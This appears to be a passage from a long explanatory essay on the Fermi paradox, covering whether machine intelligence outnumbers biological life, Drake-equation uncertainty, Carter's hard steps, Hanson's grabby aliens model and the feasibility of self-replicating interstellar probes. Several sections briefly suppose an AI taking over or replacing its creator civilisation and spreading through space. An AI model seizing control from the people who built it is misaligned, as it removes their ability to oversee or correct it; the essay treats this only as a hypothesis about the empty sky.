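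Counting minds is harder, because we don't know how many a machine population contains. Rees suggests that it might be one integrated intelligence rather than a society. If there were 100 machine populations with one mind each, and one biological civilisation with 10 billion people, biological minds would outnumber machine minds by 100 million to one. If each machine population instead ran trillions of separate copies, machine minds would be the overwhelming majority.

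It also matters whether a mind has to be conscious. In her chapter *Alien Minds* (2009), Schneider judges that superintelligent aliens would probably be conscious. She is more doubtful in Nautilus, noting that people rely on conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks, such as learning to drive. A superintelligence might find so little unfamiliar that it could do without consciousness. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that sophisticated beings have probably arisen in many different materials, and that it would be strange if only those made like us were conscious. They see no good evidence that present AI is conscious.

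If most minds are machines, we might wonder why we aren't. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that a randomly chosen observer may be more likely to be artificial than biological if machines commonly outlast their creators. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that machine observers probably never become the majority, because we should expect to be typical observers and we are biological.

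Suppose one theory predicts a single biological observer, and another predicts the same observer and 99 machines. A random observer in the second world has only a 1 per cent chance of being biological, so finding that we are biological favours the first theory by 100 to 1. The self-indication assumption cancels this exactly, because it favours the second theory by 100 to 1 for predicting 100 times as many observers. The argument also fails if the machines aren't conscious, since we could never have been one of them. It gives us little reason to change our minds about machine life unless we have already settled whether to accept the assumption and whether the machines would be conscious.

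The ratio of settled places also depends on how many places each population occupies. *The Case for Technosignatures* illustrates this with our own solar system. In 2022, only Earth had obvious life, but four planets had working technology, because probes were operating at Venus, Mars and Jupiter. A civilisation that sent machines to other stars could multiply the number of technological sites by up to about 10 billion in extreme cases. If machines last no longer than their makers and f is only 1 per cent, biological civilisations outnumber machine ones by 100 to 1. But if each machine population settles a million planetary systems and each biological civilisation stays in one, machines still occupy 10,000 times as many systems.

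### A large share of very little

B, the rate at which civilisations appear, cancels out of the ratio because it affects both sides equally. We can therefore use the ratio to work out which kind of intelligence is most common, but not whether any exists.

At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation per century, the 100-to-1 example gives 100 biological civilisations and 10,000 machine populations in the Milky Way today. If a civilisation appears only once in 10 billion years, the expected numbers fall to 0.000001 biological civilisations and 0.0001 machine populations. Machines are still 100 times as common, but the galaxy almost certainly contains neither. Similarly, when De Visscher made life extremely rare in his simulations, about 95 per cent of the galaxies were empty, and artificial intelligence was still more likely than biological intelligence in the rest.

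Dick offered the postbiological universe as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, because machines might not share the motives of living things. Rees and Livio likewise argue in Scientific American that machines need not expand. But the silence is harder to explain if machines are abundant as well as long-lived. Each of the 10,000 populations would last, on average, 50 times as long as Hart thought crossing the galaxy would take, and practically all of them would have to leave the galaxy visibly untouched to account for the silence.

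Such machines would also have had plenty of time to signal. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate that if intelligent life is common, our lack of contact limits the lifetime of technological civilisations to at most about 5,000 years under their most optimistic assumptions. They don't present this upper limit as a prediction. But if the limit is even roughly right, the galaxy can't have both frequent civilisations and machines that remain detectable for 100 million years.

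We are also most likely to find technology that lasts. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, conclude that any trace of technology we can detect in the galaxy has most likely lasted at least a million years. We would generally not have much hope of seeing a trace that lasts only about 1,000 years unless every nearby planetary system had at least one.

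If Garrett is right that the detection window is short, machines could last without our noticing them, and the Earth is already becoming harder to detect. Powerful broadcast transmitters dominated its radio output from about 1930 to 1990, but more of that output now comes from large numbers of weak digital devices, which most searches are not designed to find. Our surveys are therefore biased towards civilisations that advance slowly. This bias helps to explain the radio silence, but not why machines with so much time have not visibly used the material around us.

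The simplest way to hold that most intelligence is machine, and still explain why we have seen no sign of it, is to assume that B is very small. Rees allowed that the Earth's biosphere may be unique. If it is, there may be no machine intelligence anywhere yet, and whether most intelligence is ever machine will depend on what we build.

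## The view that no one nearby has built such machines yet

Civilisations may be so rare that nobody close enough for us to see has ever built AI. Most of the filter would then lie in the past, in the origin of life or some later stage of evolution, and we would not need AI to explain the silence. It may also be that civilisations are only now beginning to appear in any number, and that ours is one of the first in our part of the universe.

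### Why best guesses mislead

People who use the Drake equation usually multiply together one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this creates the paradox, because it treats every guess as certain.

They give a simplified example. Suppose that nine things must go right for a star to produce a civilisation, and all we know about each is that its chance lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each chance is 0.1, which gives

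0.1⁹ = 1 in a billion

At a rate of one civilisation per billion stars, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. If that figure were exactly right, the probability of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and finding ourselves in one would be a puzzle.

Sandberg and colleagues then had a computer pick all nine chances at random from the same range, many times over. The simulated galaxies still average 100 civilisations each, but a minority of very crowded galaxies contains most of the civilisations. Half of the galaxies have fewer than about nine, and 21 per cent have none. Someone this uncertain about the nine chances would have no reason to be surprised by an empty galaxy.

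The real factors are far more uncertain than this. Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. The origin of life is the largest unknown, because nobody knows the simplest chemical system that could begin to evolve, and small differences in its size greatly change the odds of it forming by chance. RNA, for example, is a chain of four kinds of unit, so there are about 10²⁴ possible chains of 40 units and about 10⁶⁰ of 100. If life could start only from one particular chain, a chain of 100 units would be about 10³⁶ times less likely to form by chance than one of 40.

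Sandberg and colleagues used a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten for the rate at which life starts. Its midpoint is one origin of life per habitable planet, a high figure that makes their argument harder to support, and its standard deviation is 50 powers of ten. They gave the other factors narrower ranges and again drew values at random. The average N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32.

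They count us as alone in the galaxy if N is below one, and alone in the observable universe if N is below one in ten billion. The table gives the probability of each, first from published guesses that they randomly recombined, then from their own ranges, and then after they accounted for various failures to detect other civilizations.

| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
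|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| and no signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| and no civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| and no sign of civilisations that use most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% |
| and no settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The width of the bell curve is a judgement, and a chemist who found an easy route to life would overturn it. But the curve is so wide that moving its midpoint up by a factor of ten billion has little effect on the result. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy is 41 per cent.

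### An unlikely past or an unlikely future

The silence is evidence against anything that would make civilisations numerous, but it should most change our estimates of the factors we knew least about. When Sandberg and colleagues took the lack of settlers into account, the median share of habitable planets with life fell from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilisation stayed at about a million years. They conclude that the filter is probably behind us, and that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

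The calculation in the last row of the table assumes that civilisations settle the galaxy, with no allowance for the chance that AI or anything else stops them. Including that chance would probably still not make AI a plausible main explanation. At Garrett's rate, no more than about one civilisation in 50 million can leave machines that spread. Few people would have expected so low a success rate from thinking about AI alone, without astronomical evidence.

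By contrast, the bell curve gives about a 43 per cent chance that life starts on fewer than one in a billion habitable planets. Garrett's figures imply that the galaxy has produced about a billion habitable planets, so this rarity alone would leave most galaxies like ours without anyone else. We already had good reason to think life might be this rare.

Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could reverse if evidence narrowed our uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven powers of ten, or if we found reason to think that an intelligent species' chance of becoming detectable is itself wildly uncertain. Anyone who thinks AI might stop practically every civilisation is in effect making a similar claim about the chance of spreading.

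### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our appearance that intelligence is rare. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total, and humans evolved roughly halfway through. Carter saw no reason why a star's lifetime should be related to how long evolution takes to produce observers. If evolution usually took much less than 10 billion years, we should have appeared when the Earth was far younger. If it usually took about 10 billion, that would be an odd coincidence. He concluded that it usually takes much longer, so most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late in their star's life.

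Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the planet has. If there are n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time T is proportional to

Tⁿ

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed. As with the burglar's locks in Hanson's example, each step on a successful planet takes about T/(n + 1) on average, and about as much time is left at the end.

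Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cancer typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell. Any particular cell is very unlikely to acquire them all in a person's lifetime, but the body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer.

Carter thought there had been only one or two hard steps, and Mills and colleagues list his candidates as the origin of the genetic code and a final advance in the brain. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) gives a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. Most writers since Carter have proposed more steps, partly because the Earth will probably become unfit for complex life in one or two billion years, long before the Sun dies. If so, we have used 70 to 80 per cent of the available time, not half.

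Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate the number of hard steps in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They put the Earth's habitable period at about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion, and about 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives about four hard steps, while setting it to 0.4 gives 12 or 13. They use six as a middle estimate and consider three to 12 plausible.

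In a letter to Inference, Hanson quotes Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who found that the expected time for each step toward intelligent life probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many powers of ten. Charles Lineweaver, who reviewed their work, seems to accept that humans were unlikely to have evolved by now, but rejects this as a reason to think that intelligent life is rare in the universe.

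### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues think we appeared late because the Earth took a long time to become habitable for us. People can live permanently only where the air has at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived here for only the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Open fires, and therefore most industry, need about 88 per cent of today's oxygen. If humans could not have evolved much sooner, we don't need improbable steps to explain why we appeared late.

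They also give an example of an event that many biologists thought had happened only once but that happened at least twice. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, and the cell's descendants include all land plants. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria between 90 and 140 million years ago, and some biologists regard these as the beginnings of chloroplasts. Only three such species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived a billion years earlier and died out, we would probably never have known about them.

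Replying in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each step might have waited for the right conditions, but asks why the steps are so evenly spaced and why the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left. Carter's model predicts both. Mills and colleagues themselves report that the five most popular candidates are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and that the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. This is only modest evidence for hard steps, because there are just five events and some writers have used even spacing to choose them.

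His other objection, which matters more for the filter, is that even if no step took a long time, something must still explain why we see no other civilizations. Hanson suggests "try-once" steps, at which a planet succeeds or fails immediately and never gets another chance. Mills and colleagues allow for some of these in the past. The Earth may have started with an unusual mass, composition or orbit, without which oxygen might rise too late or not at all. In that case the filter would still be behind us, but it would be geological rather than biological.

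They also consider the possibility that none of the steps, biological or geological, was hard. In that case, they expect technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson answers that the filter would then have to lie ahead of us. AI, or some other late filter, would have to account for more in this case than in any other. Astronomers may eventually be able to test whether the steps were easy by counting how many Earth-like planets have oxygen in their atmospheres.

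### Why we might be early

If there were hard steps on the way to civilisation, planets that stay habitable for longer are much more likely to produce one. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to do so. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. We should therefore expect most civilisations to appear around small stars in the very distant future.

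Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. S. Jay Olson's earlier model, in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), did not include the effect of hard steps. In that model, humanity arrives only slightly before the average time if nobody expands.

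Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, civilisations like ours can only begin before then, while there is still unoccupied space, even though small stars will shine for much longer. We are very early compared with the civilisations that would appear if nobody expanded, but not compared with those that appear before the universe fills.

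### The grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues call these expanding civilisations "grabby". A grabby civilisation spreads in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops only when it meets another. Civilisations that never expand this way are "quiet". The model applies equally to biological and machine civilisations.

The model has three parameters:

- **The power** describes how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from the number of hard steps in the Earth's history.
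- **The time constant** sets how soon grabby civilisations become common. They estimate it by treating today as a typical date for one to begin, since humanity might start one within 10 million years. They argue that the date is useful evidence even if we never do. In the same way, someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they think they could jump, without actually jumping.
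- **The speed of expansion** is the same for every grabby civilisation. They estimate it from the fact that we see none.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, although only about one appears per million galaxies, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. These civilisations must be spreading at more than half the speed of light, because otherwise we would easily see large regions under their control.

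If our descendants also spread, they could expect to meet another grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. With a power of six and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated results lies between 0.49 and 2.2 billion years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, it lies between 0.19 and 0.88 billion years. The chance of a meeting within 20 million years is at most a few per cent.

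### Machines that arrive just behind their own light

The model depends on the selection effect that observers like us can arise only where no expander has reached. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* used this to defend the idea that AI takeovers are common. If the machines spread at very nearly the speed of light, almost nobody would see them coming, so our empty sky would be only weak evidence that takeovers are rare.

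If machines set out from a million light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the light from their departure would reach us after 1,000,000 years and the machines after about 1,010,000. We would have about 10,000 years of warning, which is very short compared with the history of life on Earth. An observer who looked at a random time would almost certainly see either nothing or machines that had already arrived.

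The faster an expander's machines travel, the less often observers in empty space would see it. Light that set out at a given moment in the past could have reached us by now from anywhere within a sphere. Machines that set out at the same moment could have reached us only from within a smaller sphere, with (v/c)³ of the volume, where v is the speed of the machines and c is the speed of light. At half the speed of light, seven eighths of the starting points we could see are too far away for the machines to have arrived. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, only 3 per cent are too far away.

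If expanders start independently of one another and now control a fraction F of space, the chance that an observer in the remaining space sees none of them is

(1 − F)ᵏ, where k = (c/v)³ − 1

The table uses 40 per cent for F.

| Speed of expansion | Warning from a million light years away | Chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 1,000,000 years | 3% |
| 75% | 330,000 years | 50% |
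| 90% | 110,000 years | 83% |
| 99% | 10,000 years | 98% |

This agrees with Hanson and colleagues, who find that observers are more likely to see nothing than something once expanders travel faster than about 75 per cent of the speed of light. The commenter was right that very fast expanders would be hard to see.

But high speed doesn't explain why no machines have arrived. Another commenter replied that if intelligent life were common and spread this way, few new civilisations would appear late in the universe's history, because earlier ones would already have taken the space. Most civilisations that saw an empty sky would therefore live much earlier than we do.

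Garrett's rate shows how strong this reply is. If one civilisation in a million produced machines that spread, the Milky Way would have one expansion every 100 million years on average, or 50 in the last 5 billion. The chance of no expansion in that time would be about 2 × 10⁻²². Nearly all civilisations that saw an empty sky would have lived in the first few hundred million years of that period. These results are almost the same whether the machines take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy or Hart's two million.

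The first commenter accepted that it would be a problem if we had arrived late, but asked whether we had. In the grabby aliens model with a power of six, the expected number of grabby civilisations that have begun grows with the sixth power of the universe's age, so when the universe was half its present age, that number was only about one sixty-fourth of what it is now. If such civilisations are also as rare as one per million galaxies, our date is not surprisingly late. The high speed of their expansion can then explain why we don't see the distant ones, but we still need their rarity to explain why none has reached the Milky Way.

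The estimate of speed also assumes that expanders are conspicuous. Ivliev argues that machines might spread quietly, so the model limits how common expanding civilisations are more than how visible they are. Hanson and colleagues accept that expanders could be moving more slowly if the changes they make are too subtle for us to have noticed. They suggest that astronomers might then find long circular borders in the sky between changed and unchanged regions.

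### How many quiet civilisations there could be

Grabby civilisations presumably begin as quiet ones, and Hanson and colleagues calculate how many quiet civilisations would be needed for each grabby one before we should expect others in our galaxy. With a power of six, the ratio must exceed 10,000 to 1 for us to expect even one other civilisation to have existed in the Milky Way by now, and 10 million to 1 for us to expect one to be active today, even if each lasts a million years.

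The more likely civilisations like ours are to expand, therefore, the fewer neighbours we should expect to find. If one civilisation in 100 spreads, the expected number of other civilisations in the galaxy's whole history is only about 0.01. Garrett's rate implies at least 50 million, which in this model would require about 500 billion quiet civilisations for every grabby one. This is a much harsher filter than the one in 50 million that the Milky Way alone requires, because the model must also explain why no expanders have arrived from other galaxies.

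The astrophysicists David Kipping and Avi Loeb took the 10,000 to 1 ratio to mean that humanity has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming grabby. Hanson corrected them in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, explaining that the ratio is needed only if we assume there have been neighbours. If there have been none, our chance could be high. We also can't infer from the calculation whether humans would survive, because an AI that replaced us and spread would make our civilisation grabby too.

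### Whether small stars can support life

Tristan Cook rebuilt and extended the model in 2022. He examined how its results depend on the rules people use to reason from their own existence. Using the kind of reasoning he thought Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used, he failed to reproduce the conclusion that grabby civilisations lie in our future.

Cook objects that our position should make us doubt the assumptions that make us look early. In one example, half of all planets last for 5 billion years and half for 100 billion. If there were six hard steps, the longer-lived planets would be 64 million times as likely to produce a civilisation, and we would be extremely unlikely to find ourselves on a planet only 4.5 billion years old. In this example, the evidence overwhelmingly favours a single hard step. More generally, Cook argues that many hard steps fit our position only if no planet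 stays habitable for very long. If there are few hard steps or planets are short-lived, we are not especially early and do not need a deadline to explain our date.

In *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson agrees that either few hard steps or short-lived planets would also solve the puzzle. He objects that Cook's starting assumptions already favoured both. Cook's three sets of assumptions had medians of zero, one and three hard steps, and a median of about 10 billion years for the longest time a planet can stay habitable. Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years.

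When Cook tried a starting median of 500 billion years, the evidence still brought it down to 7 billion. Hanson replies that Cook's analysis gave most of the probability to cases with too few grabby civilisations to create a deadline, where short-lived planets are the only explanation left. They therefore disagree mainly about what to assume before considering the date when we appeared. Until we know whether planets around small stars can support complex life, that date is only weak evidence for grabby aliens.

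Kipping argues in *Solar Hegemony* (2025) that red dwarfs, the smallest stars, probably can't support creatures like us. Astronomers have found many Earth-sized planets in their habitable zones, but these planets may always keep the same side towards their star, and flares may strip or damage their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues answer that nearly all small stars would have to be ruled out, because there are so many and they last so long that being somewhat less suitable isn't enough. They also think these problems would matter much less on planets covered by oceans.

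Kipping also objects that nobody could disprove the existence of aliens that spread at nearly the speed of light. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) is more optimistic about testing the idea, and suggests that astronomers search regions very far from our own. It also notes that a universe with many filled regions and some empty ones fits awkwardly with the usual assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales.

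Kipping's own explanation is that small stars don't produce observers like us and that, for some other reason, aggressively expanding ("grabby") civilisations don't emerge. He thinks intelligence might be inevitable on a planet like the Earth, given a few billion years, but that the chance of it then becoming grabby may be incredibly small. Hanson points out that this would put an enormous filter ahead of us. He finds it easier to believe in a very unlikely step early in the history of life. For example, life might begin on many planets but almost always settle into a form that can never evolve into anything complex.

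## Whether self-replicating machines could cross the galaxy

Most of the arguments so far assume that machines can travel between the stars and build more machines when they arrive. If they can't, an AI that took over a civilisation would stay in its own planetary system whatever its goals, and we couldn't infer anything from the empty sky about how often such takeovers happen. Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. The case that one is possible consists of a mathematical proof, several paper designs and some simple arithmetic about distances.

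### How a machine can copy itself

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a ten-week study in the summer of 1980, explains how the mathematician John von Neumann answered an old objection that no machine could copy itself. The argument was that a machine would need a description of itself to make a copy. Because the description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

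Von Neumann's machine uses its description in two different ways:

1. It reads a tape of instructions and builds the machine they describe, which has no tape.
2. It copies the tape symbol by symbol, without following the instructions, and gives the copy to the new machine.
3. It switches the new machine on.

The tape describes only a machine without a tape, so it never has to describe itself. Living cells do something similar when they read their DNA to make proteins and copy it for their offspring.

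Von Neumann proved that a machine can copy itself from stored instructions in an imaginary world made of squares that change according to fixed rules. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a version with a body of 80 by 400 squares and a tail of 150,000 squares that holds the instructions. Von Neumann also described, but only informally, a robot floating in a sea of spare parts. It picks up one part at a time, throws back any that its instruction tape doesn't call for, and joins the rest together.

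The robot's task is easy because it finds its parts ready-made. Von Neumann pointed out that choosing complicated enough parts makes the problem trivial. A robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot could "reproduce" easily. A self-replicating probe, however, would have to make its parts from rock, ice and gas.

### From messengers to factories

The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960 that civilisations might explore the galaxy with automated probes. By his reckoning, civilisations about 10 light years apart would do best to talk by radio, while those about 1,000 light years apart could hardly communicate at all. At around 100 light years, a messenger probe would be best. It would wait in orbit around a promising planet until it detected radio broadcasts, then repeat them back to attract attention. The sending civilisation would have to build every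 probe itself.

Freitas designed a probe that would build its own successors. He started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's star, six light years away. His version would stop there and reproduce:

1. The probe accelerates for four years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years, and brakes for about four.
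2. It enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne package of machines, the "seed".
3. Robots mine and refine the moon's rock, while factories hanging from balloons in the planet's atmosphere collect fuel.
4. For 500 years the seed makes more machines like itself, growing by 1.3 per cent a year, until it has become a factory of 346,000 tonnes.
5. The factory spends another 500 years building and fuelling a new probe, copies the stored instructions into it, and launches it.

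Growing the factory first is much faster. Freitas calculated that the original seed would take 390,000 years to build a probe directly. If the seed grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, the factory could in theory produce three probes every two years.

The NASA study, done the same year, considered a factory on the Moon. A 100-ton seed would use lunar materials to expand, make useful products and eventually build copies of itself. People would direct it from a distance and could improve each new version. The participants found no contradiction in the idea of a self-replicating machine. They identified a central practical problem called "closure", which is whether the factory could supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique it needed.

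### How long the crossing would take

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used the idea of self-replicating probes to strengthen Hart's argument. A civilisation would have to pay only for the first probe, because the rest would use materials from other systems. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises the argument, any advanced civilisation could build such probes, and they would multiply so fast on geological timescales that they should now be everywhere in the galaxy. We see none, so Tipler concluded that no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that wise civilisations would avoid building anything so dangerous.

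The time that the probes need to cross a distance D is

T = D/v + (D/h) × b

where v is their speed, h is the length of each hop between stars, and b is the time they spend building copies at each stop. Suppose the probes cross 100,000 light years in hops of 5 light years, travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, and take 500 years to build copies. They spend 10 million years travelling and another 10 million at their 20,000 stops. The total of 20 million years is only 0.2 per cent of the galaxy's age.

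Distance limits the expansion much more than the speed of copying does. If each probe builds two more, the number of new probes doubles every 1,000 years. After 37 doublings there would be more than 100 billion, enough for every star in the galaxy. But in those 37,000 years the probes could have travelled only 185 light years, and about 60,000 star systems lie within that distance.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Length of hop | Building time per stop | Time to cross the galaxy |
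|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 light years | 500 years | 2 million years |
| 10% | 5 light years | 50 years | 2 million years |
| 10% | 5 light years | 500 years | 11 million years |
| 1% | 5 light years | 500 years | 20 million years |
| 1% | 5 light years | 5,000 years | 110 million years |
| 0.1% | 5 light years | 500 years | 110 million years |
| 0.01% | 5 light years | 500 years | 1 billion years |

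Making the probes ten times faster cuts the crossing time by less than half if they still stop for 500 years every 5 light years. Freitas's probe would take about 18 million years to cross the galaxy and would spend less than a million of them in flight. The speed in the bottom row is 30 kilometres a second, less than twice that of Voyager 1. Even at that speed, a civilisation that began two billion years ago would have had time to send probes across the galaxy.

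Published estimates differ mainly because they assume different speeds and stops. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives Hart's range as 650,000 to 2 million years at a tenth of the speed of light. The lower figure is the time to travel 65,000 light years without stopping. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* gives Tipler's range as 4 million to 300 million years. Real probes would sometimes fail or take indirect routes, but even if that made our 20-million-year crossing ten times longer, it would still take only 2 per cent of the galaxy's age.

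Probes that can't copy themselves would explore the galaxy much more slowly than probes that can. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* simulated fleets in which each large probe carried eight smaller ones. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) reports that in those simulations, eight large probes took 292 million years to explore about 4 per cent of the galaxy, while 200 took 15 million years. At those rates, exploring the whole galaxy would take more than 7 billion years with eight large probes and nearly 400 million with 200.

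*Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) finds that self-replicating probes do better than single-use ones when a search covers more than 1,000 stars and reaches beyond 100 light years. A civilisation might therefore not bother with replication for a smaller search. The paper infers that a non-replicating alien probe found in the solar system would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light years, and a self-replicating one probably from much farther away.

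### Why machines would travel better than people

Ivliev compares the needs of a machine seed with those of a biological colony. Colonists need life support, medical care, heavy shielding, and a society that can survive the journey. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a trip of 5 light years takes 500 years, or about 20 human generations, but a machine could spend most of that time switched off.

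A probe without people aboard could also be much lighter than a crewed ship. Armstrong and Sandberg observe in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a spaceship with human couples, life support and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe but would weigh thousands of tonnes. A 5,000-tonne ship would need 500,000 times as much energy as Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe to reach the same speed.

A civilisation could accept many more failures among self-replicating probes than among colony ships, because few people would join a ship that was likely to fail. If each successful probe launches two others, the number of probes will grow on average as long as more than half succeed. Freitas thought one factory might last 5,000 years and launch nine probes, in which case more than one in nine would have to succeed.

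Machines would also have more possible destinations. Settlers would have to find a habitable planet or build somewhere to live, while a probe would need only raw materials and energy. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the engineer Alex Ellery estimates that planetary systems can provide suitable materials if their stars have at least a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements. He thinks the vast majority of stars in the galaxy's outer thin disc and inner thick disc meet this threshold.

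Radiation can still damage a machine, particularly its memory. Freitas's seed carries six copies of its instructions and buries three of them on the far side of the moon. Its computers read two copies and check a third if the two differ. Each copy contains about 9 trillion bits, or just over a terabyte. With the technology of 1980, the six copies would have weighed 54 tonnes, an eighth of the whole seed. A memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold a terabyte, so storing the instructions has become far easier.

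### Making every part from rock

The most serious engineering problem is closure, a machine's ability to make all of its own parts. If a 443-tonne seed factory could make 99 per cent of its own mass from local rock, each copy would still need 4.4 tonnes of parts from home. Supplying them might be manageable on the Moon, but a line of 20,000 copies across the galaxy would need almost 90,000 tonnes of parts that none of the factories could make.

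Computer chips would probably be among the hardest parts to make. Freitas assumed that, per kilogram of their own mass, his robots could process ordinary materials about 1,600 times as fast as they could make electronics. Making enough computers for the factory would have required about 700 tonnes of chip-making robots at the start, far more than the entire seed. He therefore proposed that half of the machines set aside for this work spend 267 years multiplying as ordinary manufacturing robots, then rebuild themselves to make chips.

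This gives the seed enough capacity, but only if the robots can make chips from moon rock. They would have to purify the materials, grow crystals, etch circuits and test the results, and build all the equipment for this work. Timothy B. Lee doubts that people could quickly restart Earth's chip factories without their experienced workers, and a probe would have to start without the machines too.

Rare elements could also slow the work. Freitas's factory would have to process 61 billion tonnes of rock over 500 years to build one probe. By his figures, about two thirds of that rock would be needed just for molybdenum, so engineers would have good reason to choose materials that are common everywhere.

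We know that closure, a system's ability to make all of its own parts, is possible in some form. A bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can make a complete copy of itself, though it can't build a spacecraft. Human industry can build spacecraft and all the machines used to make them, but it is spread across a planet and depends on people. Nobody knows how small an industrial system could be and still achieve closure without help.

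A large minimum seed size would make crossing the galaxy harder but would not rule it out. Even a seed weighing a million tonnes would need only 4.5 × 10²¹ joules of kinetic energy to travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Humanity uses that much energy in seven or eight years, and the Sun emits it in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. Engines and fuel would multiply the energy needed, but a civilisation with large solar collectors could still supply it. The difficulty of closure would stop every civilisation from spreading only if closure were impossible at any practical size.

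### From one galaxy to millions

If machines could cross our galaxy, they might also reach others. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take for a civilisation to send probes to every galaxy within reach. The probes would travel directly to each galaxy rather than from star to star, because in nearly empty space a longer journey takes more time but hardly any more energy. On arrival, each probe would build equipment to launch others towards the stars of that galaxy. Two or three generations of probes could reach almost every star, instead of the 20,000 generations in our example.

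A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, made from the planet Mercury, would supply the power. A square kilometre of solar panels would power the first mining machines, which would send material into orbit to become more collectors. The collectors would beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining. If each batch of material took five years to process, the machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. Electromagnetic guns would then launch the probes, which would need to carry fuel only for braking.

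| Rocket used for braking | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass per probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Collecting time for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

These times assume that the self-replicating part of the probe weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this figure partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh one gram and grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil, water and air, and it doesn't have to make metals or computers.

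Armstrong and Sandberg also considered a 500-tonne replicator, based on Freitas's design. The collecting time rises to 938 years with fission, 11,400 years with fusion and 4,390 years with antimatter. These times are still very short compared with the age of the galaxy, but they don't take the fuel supply into account. The fission version would need tens of thousands of times as much uranium as they estimate Mercury contains. A civilisation with such heavy replicators would have to use another kind of rocket, travel more slowly or aim at far fewer galaxies.

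Armstrong and Sandberg then reversed the calculation to find how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have come from 2.6 million galaxies if they set out two billion years ago. The number rises to 388 million if they travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light and set out five billion years ago.

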